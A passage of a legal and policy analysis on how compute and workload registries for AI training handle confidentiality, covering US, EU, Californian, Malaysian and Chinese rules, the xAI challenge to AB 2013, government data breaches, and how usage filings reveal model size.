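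Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act has a related weakness. The act lets the president demand information from industry and was the basis for a 2024 proposal to collect reports on large AI clusters. Section 705(d) forbids officials to publish information if the president considers it confidential or if "the person furnishing such information" asks for confidentiality. The person furnishing a registry report would be the provider, so the customer would depend on the provider to ask. The president can also lift the protection by determining that secrecy is contrary to the interest of national defense. Where it applies, section 705(d) is stronger than Exemption 4 because it prohibits publication, while the exemption only permits an agency to withhold information. Anyone who willfully violates section 705(d) faces up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

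The Trade Secrets Act protects a customer better because it covers the confidential business information of any person or company, whoever supplied it. A federal employee who discloses such information without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and mandatory dismissal. Courts have generally held that the act covers at least as much as Exemption 4, so an agency usually can't choose to release exempt information. But the act does not cover state officials or most outside contractors, who may be running a registry's computers.

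Owners cannot bring prosecutions themselves, but they can challenge a release in court. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the carmaker tried to stop the government from releasing reports about its employment of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that Chrysler had no right to sue under FOIA or the Trade Secrets Act, but could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. That act lets people challenge agency decisions that are contrary to law, which would include a release that violated the Trade Secrets Act. The Court also held that an agency can't authorize a release merely by writing an internal rule, because it needs a properly made regulation based on power Congress has given it.

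Lawyers call this a reverse-FOIA suit. It may be more useful to a customer than the right to compensation in *Monsanto*, because it can prevent publication.

### Whether the customer would hear in time

A reverse-FOIA suit helps an owner only if the owner learns of the request before the agency releases the records. President Reagan's 1987 Executive Order 12600 requires agencies to notify the "submitter" of confidential commercial information and allow time for objections. It defines the submitter as whoever provided the information to the government, which for a workload registry is the compute provider.

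The provider has little reason to object and may not tell the customer. Many cloud contracts promise to warn customers about government demands for their data, but a provider could reasonably read that promise as covering the files a customer stores and not the provider's own billing records. FOIA gives agencies 20 working days to decide on most requests. They often take longer, but a customer can't rely on the delay.

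One argument for a broader duty is that the Justice Department's own FOIA rules treat a company as a submitter if it provided information "directly or indirectly", which might include a cloud customer. Large AI developers can also negotiate contracts that require immediate notice, though smaller ones have less bargaining power. The simplest solution would be for the registry rule to treat the named customer as a submitter. The registrar would already have the customer's name and contact details, so it could notify the customer directly with little effort.

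### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to protect confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. The duty extends to outside experts and applies no matter who supplied the information, so a cloud customer would have fewer problems than under section 705(d).

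Article 78 also limits authorities to requesting data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it. The American statutes described above contain no duty to delete, and old records remain open to new requests and to theft.

Article 78 does not require authorities to warn the owner before a release, and it makes exceptions for the situations listed in the EU's 2016 trade-secrets directive, such as journalism and the exposure of wrongdoing. EU institutions must also answer public requests for documents. They can normally refuse if release would harm someone's commercial interests, but this protection, unlike Exemption 4, does not apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

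The AI Act largely avoids the problem of the absent customer because it requires the developer to supply the figures. A company that makes a general-purpose model must document the computing used to train it and give that information to the EU's AI Office on request. The owner of the secret therefore writes the filing and can mark what is sensitive. But the regulator hears only from the company with the most reason to understate the figure, which is why proposals for workload registries rely on compute providers instead.

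### California requires publication

California's AB 2013 goes further than any closed registry because it requires developers to publish information themselves. Since January 1, 2026, a company that offers a generative AI system to Californians has had to post a high-level summary of its training data on its website. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the twelve topics the law lists. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be a range) and their types, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. The developer also has to describe any cleaning of the data and its purpose, state when it collected the data and first used it, and disclose whether it used synthetic data.

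California's AB 2013 applies to models released since 2022, even those that few people still use, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). It exempts systems used only for cybersecurity or aircraft operation, and those made only for national security and available only to federal bodies. Developers do not have to publish weights, architecture or the datasets themselves, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026). AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the state attorney general would have to enforce it through California's general law on unfair competition.

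xAI sued on December 29, 2025. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked the court to suspend the law while the case continued. It argued that developers compete by finding good data that their rivals are not using, and that the summaries would give those rivals a roadmap. Consumers, in its view, care how well a model performs and have little use for technical facts about its data.

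xAI drew three constitutional claims from this. The first was that California was taking its trade secrets without paying. xAI argued that this was automatically a taking, citing *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a California regulation that gave union organizers access to farms. If not, it argued, AB 2013 was still a taking under the *Penn Central* test. The second claim was that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing xAI to speak. The third was that the law was too vague. xAI said it did not make clear which datasets it covered or how much detail it required, so cautious companies would reveal more than they had to.

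Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026, in the ruling mentioned earlier that found xAI's account of its datasets too abstract. Nathan and colleagues quote him as finding the takings claim unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled", since xAI had not shown how its datasets differed from other companies'. Mondaq adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. This suggests that companies can comply without exposing anything valuable, though a rival with ordinary data would also find it easy to comply.

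xAI faces an awkward problem here, because it has to describe its secrets in order to protect them. Courts deal with this routinely by letting companies file details under seal, so xAI may be able to repair the claim. Bernal seemed to leave room for that. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction at this stage required more than a possibility.

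xAI's best takings argument concerns the law's timing. xAI says that California used to protect these secrets, and that AB 2013 covers models companies built before the legislature passed it in 2024. Developers could not have considered the new terms when they chose data for those models. xAI can also cite *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the First Circuit appeals court ruled against a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish tobacco companies' ingredient lists. California can reply that a high-level summary reveals much less than a full ingredient list. For models built after 2024, it can add that developers knew the rule when they chose to offer their products in the state.

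### The argument about speech

Most laws that dictate what people must say face strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. Courts are more lenient about commercial speech. They are most lenient about required statements that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, under the standard set in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Much of xAI's speech claim therefore depends on whether its summary is commercial speech.

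Bernal thought it probably was, because the summary helps people choose between AI models. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to influence the output of xAI's models by exposing data that the state considers biased. Bernal answered that the language about bias came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and that nothing in the law's text pointed to such an aim.

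xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. California called the summaries "classic commercial speech" in its July brief, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting the state, compared them to an ingredient label. It listed people who might want the information, such as artists who wonder whether developers pay for training data and businesses worried about legal liability. That is a reasonable answer to xAI's claim that consumers care only about performance, although some of the twelve topics, such as the date when a developer first used a dataset, are harder to connect to any purchase. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief for the state's side, which argues for a relaxed standard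 whenever a law promotes accurate information about a commercial product.

The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges appeared skeptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal is only about the injunction, so the case could continue whichever side wins.

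A ruling for either side would apply only partly to a workload registry. If California may require publication, a government should find it easier to defend a closed registry against a takings claim, because rivals would not see the filings. For the same reason, a closed registry might survive even if California loses. On speech, however, a government could not use one of California's main justifications, that disclosure helps consumers choose a product, because consumers would not see the filings either. It would have to rely on another interest, such as national security.

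A reporting requirement can also fail a First Amendment challenge even if the reports are kept confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state confidential lists of their major donors. The state rarely used the lists to start investigations, and it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 confidential documents online. The case concerned people's freedom to join and support causes in private, which a cloud customer would struggle to invoke. But the Court's reasoning is a good argument against collecting more information from everyone than the registrar will use.

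### Drug prices and emissions

The drug-price decision concerns a law that resembles a closed registry more than AB 2013 does. Oregon requires drugmakers to report their costs, revenue and reasons when the price of an expensive drug rises by 10 percent or more in a year. The state posts most of this online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release. By December 2023, companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, according to the trade association that challenged the law. The Ninth Circuit noted in its August 2025 opinion, reprinted in PhRMA's *Appendix* (2026), that the state had never released one.

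The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim that every release under the public-interest exception would be a taking, because publication is not automatically a taking and none of the *Penn Central* factors supported the challenge to the law as a whole. Judge Carlos Bea, who disagreed with his colleagues about speech, agreed with them about takings. He reasoned that companies could not reasonably expect absolute protection because Oregon's trade-secret law had long contained a public-interest exception. A registry with a similar exception would leave its customers in the same weak position, though they could still challenge the release of a particular secret.

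The drugmakers have asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. PhRMA (2026) asks, among other things, whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever reasonably expect the government to protect their secrets. If they can't, a government could weaken AI companies' claims just by regulating those companies more. xAI has filed a brief supporting the drugmakers. In June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its views, according to *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026).

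The climate decision, from November 9, 2026, is less favorable to registries. California had required large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, ruling 2–1, allowed this for a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys. The court found that California probably could not require companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions. It held that those emissions were too remote from a company's own business for the reports to count as commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny, and the requirement failed.

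A compute provider could argue that a workload report is also about somebody else's activities. The government's best answer is that the provider sells chip-hours, so a record of how many it sold, and to whom, describes its own transactions. This answer seems right to me for customer identity, chip counts and total operations, but less convincing for a statement of what the customer was trying to build.

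### Usage figures and searches

Whether a provider already knows something from its own business or would have to find it out also matters under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. In *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) examined both amendments and concluded that a government can probably require providers to report usage figures.

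For searches, Lu relied on the third-party doctrine. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a telephone user had no constitutional expectation of privacy in the numbers he dialed, because he had given them to the phone company, which recorded them for business purposes. A cloud customer's usage logs and payment details are similar. For speech, Lu argued that usage figures meet the *Zauderer* standard because they are facts that providers already record and nobody seriously disputes what they mean.

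Lu was less confident about a rule requiring providers to judge whether a model could help with malicious activity, as a draft US rule from January 2024 would have done. A provider would have to decide what the model was for and what counted as malicious, possibly without seeing the data. The climate decision later supported this concern, because the Ninth Circuit also ruled against requiring companies to publish subjective and predictive judgments about climate risk.

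Lu's conclusion about usage figures is open to challenge under *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The Supreme Court held in that case that the third-party doctrine did not cover a phone company's detailed records of a customer's movements, because they revealed so much about the person's life. A computing customer could make a similar argument about second-by-second chip readings if they exposed its architecture, though a company's designs are less personal than an individual's movements. Monthly totals would be much harder to protect this way.

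The provider also has its own rights. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because a hotel owner who refused could be arrested without first having a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. The Court did not object to the requirement to keep a register. A registry that relied on scheduled reports and let providers contest unusual requests before any penalty would be legally safer than one that allowed surprise inspections of customer records.

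### Access to encrypted workloads

Lu thought that forcing providers to look inside customers' workloads would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data and hold the keys. They also offer confidential computing, which aims to hide data from the provider even while chips process it. Lu compared encryption to locking a briefcase, which courts have treated as a sign that the owner reasonably expects privacy.

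A search by a private company does not normally violate the Fourth Amendment, but it can if the company is acting as the government's agent. Lu drew on cases about technology companies that find images of child sexual abuse. US law requires companies to report the images they find but does not require them to look, and several appeals courts have held that companies that search voluntarily are not government agents. Providers would not be searching voluntarily if a law ordered them to examine training data, particularly as the leading providers have designed their services to avoid seeing it.

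The legal scholar Orin Kerr disputes one part of this reasoning. He argues that encrypting a message is like writing it in code or a foreign language, and that the Fourth Amendment has never prevented the police from translating what they lawfully obtain. Lu replied that a good encryption key is unlike a foreign language because nobody can work it out from general knowledge, and that later Supreme Court decisions give more weight to how people use technology. Courts also disagree about whether customers give up privacy by accepting a provider's terms of service.

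The government can also argue, without relying on encryption, that the Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches. Officials could therefore get a warrant for a particular workload. Courts have allowed warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated businesses, including mines and junkyards, if the law limits when inspectors may come and what they may examine. Cloud computing is not one of these businesses. Congress could try to change that by regulating large AI clusters closely, but *Patel* suggests that judges would be reluctant to agree.

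Lu's second objection was that forcing a provider to write decryption software would be compelled speech. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to bypass the security of an iPhone used by a mass shooter. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never settled the question. Some courts have treated encryption code as protected speech in academic settings, where programmers use it to exchange ideas. Lu argued that this protection should extend to cloud companies because their software reflects their public promises about privacy. If it did, a general order to build a backdoor would face strict scrutiny, and Lu expected the order to fail because it would expose everyone's data to find a few dangerous projects.

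This is a weaker argument than the one about searches. Code that unlocks a file mainly performs a function, and engineers routinely write code to satisfy regulations without endorsing them. A provider could also publicly tell its customers that it disagreed with the order. Since 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act has required telephone companies to build networks that allow lawful wiretaps, and no court has struck it down as compelled speech. But the act does not require a phone company to decrypt a customer's messages unless the company supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. A registry law with the same limit would not require a provider to decrypt any workload for which only the customer held the key.

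## What existing registries collect and how well they keep it confidential

Governments have mostly asked for less revealing information, such as who the customer is and how many chips it uses. None of the registries described below would require a provider to decrypt a customer's workload. They differ more in who supplies the information and who can see it than in what they collect.

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Place on the ladder | Who holds the records |
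|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of January 2024 | Unfinished when the order behind it ended | Rungs 1, 3 and 4, for foreign customers' training runs | Cloud providers and the Commerce Department |
| US proposal of September 2024 | Unfinished when the order behind it ended | Rungs 2 to 4, plus safety tests and security measures | The Commerce Department |
| US remote-access rule | In force | Mostly rung 1, with some of rung 2 | Data centers and chip suppliers, who must show them to the Commerce Department |
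| Malaysia's disclosure law | Bill expected in 2027 | Rung 2 and part of rung 1 | The Malaysian government |
| EU data center database | In operation | Rung 2, plus yearly energy and traffic totals | The European Commission and national governments |
| China's algorithm filings | In force | Descriptions of the algorithms and data on rung 6 | The internet regulator, which publishes a part |

### The two US proposals of 2024

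Both proposals came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. The first, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024), would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any deal that could let one train a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. BIS left the technical threshold to later rules.

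The provider would have had 15 days to file. Its report would have named the customer and its beneficial owners, meaning anyone with substantial control or at least a 25 percent stake. It would also have included payment details, including credit card numbers, and the IP addresses used to manage the account, with the time of each visit. For the training run, BIS wanted the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and "information on training practices". It also wanted to know how the trained weights would be protected and what serious security breaches, if any, had occurred in the past four years.

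Most of these items belong on rungs 1 and 3, but "training practices" could cover information on much higher rungs. The proposal gave the type of chip as one example and did not define the phrase further, so BIS could have read it to include parts of a training recipe. BIS could also have sent follow-up questions about anything that raised national security concerns. A provider that did not know the answers would have had to ask its customer.

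Foreign resellers would have reported to their US supplier, which would have passed the report to BIS, so a customer's plans could have gone through two companies before reaching the government. The proposal would have required providers to restrict customers' identity records to people who needed them, and to keep those records for two years after an account closed or was last used. Its section on training reports set no similar limits for officials, although a general rule in the same part of the regulations restricts public release of what companies file.

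The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" about the measures' effect on businesses and on users who value the privacy of commercial information. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the goal of stopping foreign hackers in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but expected the measures to be ineffective. Providers would have borne the cost of compliance, so they had reasons to object even if their reports would have stayed confidential.

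The second proposal, published in the Federal Register in September 2024, would have required developers to report on themselves. Each quarter, a US company would have told BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any computing cluster above the size threshold in Executive Order 14110, that it planned within six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS about training activities, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

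BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that they would together spend 5,000 hours a year on their answers. If all 15 had filed, each would have spent more than 300 hours a year, which suggests that BIS wanted much more than a few numbers.

The quarterly notices would have been short but unusually sensitive because they covered future plans. A notice due on April 15 would have covered plans up to October 15, so it could have revealed a training run before it began. BIS's draft had companies send the notices by email, but BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

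The September proposal was clearer about confidentiality than the January one. BIS promised to treat everything it received as confidential under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, so companies would not have had to request protection for each answer. Developers would also have filed the reports on their own models, but a cloud company reporting a new cluster might still have revealed something about the customer it was building the cluster for.

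The government can still use filings that it keeps from the public. In *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, an analysis by the law firm Skadden, Egan, Simon and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the information could inform future export controls on AI models. A developer might therefore supply the evidence for restrictions on its own sales. Even without a leak, that possibility gives companies a reason to reveal as little as they can.

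Other critics disagreed about how much BIS should collect. Omaar argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that computing thresholds could miss capable models and burden open-source projects. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, wanted broader reporting on safety tests and a chip registry to track large concentrations of hardware.

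President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, before either proposal became final. This removed the legal basis for the reports on AI training, but not for the identity checks in the January 2024 proposal, which rested on a separate order he had signed in 2021. BIS had already collected some of the information through a mandatory survey, sent in January 2024 to companies it believed were developing powerful models. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the survey a pilot. The revocation did not require BIS to delete the answers.

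### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) aimed the remote-access rule at data centers in third countries. The rule addresses the rental gap that Egan and Heim described, but it does not create a central list of cloud customers.

A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the center will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The total includes capacity across linked data centers, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting one pool of chips among several buildings.

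National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) translates the threshold, a total score of 12 million, into hardware. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each number it handles, with each multiply-and-add counted as two operations. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 15,832. It therefore takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. Five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system also exceed it.

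This is small by frontier AI standards. At the per-chip speed Heim and colleagues assumed for their 60,000-chip training run, 758 H100s would need well over a decade to complete 10^26 operations. The rule can therefore require checks on customers that the September 2024 proposal would not have covered.

The data center must check whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. The supplier must obtain information about those checks, keep it, and be able to show it to BIS. If the data center cannot or will not answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The supplier must also warn the buyer that a later change of use may require a license, as Jones Day explains. A data center therefore has to keep checking new customers after the chips arrive.

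BIS receives some information without requesting it, through monthly reports from chip suppliers. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a license unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent and the supplier files these reports. According to National Law Review (2026), the reports identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. An official could add up a year of reports to estimate how many chips a US cloud company had installed in Malaysia.

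Ownership checks alone will not always be enough. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a customer from a permitted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A data center can look up who owns its customer, but company registers don't show whom the customer works for. The data center would have to ask, and an AI developer may regard its client list as a trade secret. The customer could sign a declaration instead of disclosing its records, but the data center would then have no proof that it was true.

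The rule creates a different confidentiality problem from the one a government registry creates, because private suppliers hold much of the information. The laws that punish officials for leaking business secrets do not generally apply to a chipmaker's sales staff. Chipmakers may also have a commercial interest in knowing who rents their products. Nvidia, for example, invests in both cloud companies and AI developers.

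A data center might be able to limit this exposure by describing its checks and answering yes or no, without naming anyone, because the wording refers to information about "whether any data center customers" have prohibited owners. But a supplier that could be penalized for a wrong answer will probably want more detail.

The rule also gives operators reason to keep old usage records. BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already required a license when a Chinese company used more than half of a foreign data center's total computing. It has advised companies that broke the 2023 rule to disclose the violation. An operator would need each customer's past usage figures to know whether it had broken that rule.

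Data centers already serving the listed companies above the new threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves these customers from the rest. That would make it easier to prove compliance without discussing other customers' use.

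BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and the rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. The rule's text also does not cover chips in US data centers. The January 2024 proposal would have covered foreign customers of those data centers.

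### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia has many of the data centers that the US rule targets, and its government knows little about their customers. On November 12, 2026, Johari Abdul Ghani, the investment, trade and industry minister, announced that a law would make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He later narrowed the plan to chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The narrower plan would help Malaysia enforce American restrictions but would not give it a complete count of the country's computing power.

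Johari has also asked for a list of buyers, which could show who owns the chips but not necessarily who uses them. His ministry had no details from operators about their customers based in China, and planned to collect this information as the new requirements took effect. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found the gap understandable because operators had never had to disclose such details and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some operators provide only the building, power and cooling for machines that belong to others, and may not know who ultimately uses them.

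A disclosure law would probably override these agreements, which usually make an exception for legal demands. But the government does not expect to introduce its bill until 2027. In the meantime, an American chip supplier may ask a Malaysian operator about its customers, and the operator may be unsure whether the question counts as a legal demand. Answering may breach a contract, but refusing counts as a warning sign under the US rule.

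Tan advised setting up a secure, confidential reporting system first, so that authorities could identify the affected facilities without exposing commercial information. Malaysia has a strong incentive to reassure customers, because data centers made up 35.2 percent of the investment it approved between January and September 2026.

### The European Union's closed energy database

The European Union runs a registry that keeps every facility's figures confidential. The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive applies to data centers whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, and a 2024 regulation sets out what their operators must report each year. The registry is meant to save energy rather than monitor AI, but it collects information that could interest an AI developer's rivals, including each site's owner, location, power capacity and electricity use, the capacity of its servers,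 and how much data goes in and out.

Someone with access to all this data could guess that a site with heavy power use and little outside traffic was training models. But the annual totals could not show when a particular training run began, and most sites serve many customers. The figures would reveal the most about a building rented entirely by one AI developer.

The regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep all information about individual data centers confidential, on the ground that it affects the commercial interests of owners and operators. The public sees only totals for each country and for the EU. An operator does not have to explain why a particular figure is sensitive, so its water consumption gets the same protection as its server capacity. The directive itself, by contrast, requires operators to publish their figures, except for trade secrets and other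 information that the law protects.

The confidentiality clause came from industry submissions. Operators argue that a competitor could use capacity and energy figures to estimate a site's costs and how much of it is empty, and then undercut its prices. They also owe confidentiality to their customers and worry about the physical security of their buildings. They can also argue that companies report more honestly when they do not expect the results to be published.

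Critics reply that people who live near a data center have a legitimate interest in its use of local power and water, and cannot judge from national totals whether it is wasteful. Some of the information is also not very secret, since Google publishes energy efficiency figures for individual campuses. Because the Commission withholds each site's records, outsiders cannot easily tell which operators have failed to report.

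Only about a third of the data centers covered by the regulation reported in the first round. This weakens the argument that confidentiality produces good reporting but does not refute it, because the system was new and some operators may not have known about it or been ready. Publishing the data might have lowered the reporting rate further, or it might have embarrassed more operators into filing.

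In September 2026, critics challenged the clause in a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information held by governments. The treaty lets authorities withhold commercial secrets, but they must interpret this exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. The critics have a good argument, because a clause that makes every figure confidential in advance leaves authorities little room to consider that interest. The treaty's stronger disclosure rule for information about emissions may help them less, since much of a data center's pollution comes from power stations elsewhere.

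The treaty's compliance committee's findings are not binding, although the EU amended its law in 2021 after an earlier finding went against it. A workload registry should be less vulnerable to this kind of challenge because a customer's name or chip count is not obviously environmental information. It would be more vulnerable if it kept electricity and water figures in the same file.

The EU's proposed rating scheme for data centers might satisfy some of the critics. A rating can let people compare the efficiency of two sites without seeing the underlying figures. A workload registry could similarly announce that a developer had stayed below a legal threshold without revealing by how much. The public would still have to trust whoever calculated the result.

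### China's algorithm filings

China's system collects information about what algorithms do. Since March 2022, companies have had to file details of recommendation algorithms that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, later extended this duty to generative AI services open to the public. The 2022 regulation requires a company to supply the algorithm's type and field of use, a self-assessment of its risks, and a description for publication. It does not require the company to report its chip counts or training operations.

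The regulator publishes a short entry for each algorithm and keeps the self-assessment private, so a company can explain its product to the public without giving rivals the technical details. The self-assessment may still describe data and models, so it can contain information close to the secrets on rung 6, even though the company does not submit the code or weights.

The regulation also requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential. This may deter an official from helping a competitor, but it offers less protection from other parts of the Chinese state, given the country's broad intelligence law. Foreign companies would have particular reason to worry about this.

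### When governments lose business data

Hackers can steal information that confidentiality rules protect. In 2016, they exploited a software flaw in EDGAR, the system through which companies file financial reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and took test versions of filings. Most filings on EDGAR soon become public, but companies could send test versions first, and some of these contained real results.

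In January 2019, the SEC alleged that traders had used the stolen results to trade before at least 157 earnings announcements, making at least $4.1 million. The SEC had fixed the flaw in 2016 but did not disclose the intrusion until September 2017, after it learned that someone might have traded on the information.

The stolen earnings figures were valuable because the thieves had them before the public did, often by only hours or days. A stolen notice about a planned training run would be valuable for the same reason. The SEC could look for suspicious trades, but a rival AI company that used a stolen notice to time a product release might leave no similar evidence.

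After the breach, the SEC reduced the amount of recent, sensitive information it held. It had planned to make investment funds file details of their holdings every month. In 2019 it let them keep the monthly records and file them after the end of each quarter, when the information would be less useful to a thief. A compute registry could likewise delay collecting any figures that officials did not need immediately.

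In January 2024, intruders breached the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps other US agencies defend their networks. They used a remote-access device to enter its Chemical Security Assessment Tool, where high-risk chemical plants had submitted lists of hazardous chemicals, assessments of their weaknesses, and security plans. CISA had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruders' reach, and it found no evidence that anyone had copied the information. It still warned the plants in June that someone might have accessed their submissions.

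Congress had let the chemical program's legal authority expire in July 2023, six months before the intrusion, but the records were still stored. The answers to BIS's 2024 survey raise the same concern, as would any registry kept after its legal authority expired. A rule could require deletion by a set date, whether or not Congress renewed the program.

CISA also had trouble warning some of the people affected. Plants had submitted the names of employees and visitors for the government to check for terrorist ties, but CISA had not collected their contact details, so it had to ask the plants to pass on the warning. A registry that received customers' names from cloud providers would have the same difficulty unless it also collected their current contact details.

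The Commerce Department, which would have run both 2024 reporting schemes, has also been hacked. In 2006, hackers working through Chinese servers forced BIS to replace hundreds of computers and restrict its staff's internet use for more than a month. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email. The following year, BIS proposed that AI developers email it their plans for the next six months. An encrypted filing system with separately stored keys, like the one that seems to have protected the chemical plants' data, would have been safer.

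## What usage records, telemetry and power measurements reveal about a model

A thief who copied a workload registry's files would find mostly company names, chip counts, dates and usage totals. A competitor could use these records to estimate a model's size, although they don't describe the model. Regulators may also want readings from the chips, because usage totals don't show whether the chips were training a model. Those readings are riskier to collect, because researchers have recovered parts of model designs from similar readings.

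### Estimating a model's size from a filing

Suppose a filing shows that a developer used 20,000 chips for 90 days. A rival can look up the chip's top speed, say 10^15 operations per second. It can also assume that the chips achieved about 40 percent of that speed, which is typical of large training runs because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

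20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations

A rule of thumb connects this total to the model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or word fragments in its training text. For each token, the chips use every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computing, or about four more operations per parameter.

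Dividing the total by six gives the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, about 10^25. Many combinations give that product, so the rival has to guess how many tokens the developer used per parameter. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that about 20 tokens per parameter gave the best model for a fixed amount of computing. Many developers now use more, because a smaller model costs less to run after training.

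| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 720 billion | About 14 trillion |
| 100 | About 320 billion | About 32 trillion |
| 500 | About 140 billion | About 72 trillion |

Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 can be used to check the method. Meta trained the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. From that total alone, a rival assuming 20 to 100 training tokens per parameter would have estimated between 250 and 560 billion parameters.

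At a given ratio, the estimated size grows only with the square root of the total, so an error in the total produces a proportionally smaller error in the estimate. If the chips in the example had run at 30 or 50 percent of top speed, the 720 billion in the table would become about 620 or 800 billion. The time spent on experiments has a larger effect. If only a quarter of the computing went into the final model, the estimate would fall by half, to 360 billion.

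The formula also counts only the parameters a model uses for each token. Many leading models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a small part of the network. *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that a large 2026 model uses about an eighth of its parameters for each token. If so, a model that used 720 billion parameters per token would have almost 6 trillion in total.

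Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, complicates the estimate further. The model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts it to favor the attempts that score well. Much of the computing is spent producing the attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token instead of six. A total covering both stages therefore doesn't fit the formula, and the filing would not show how the developer divided its computing between them.

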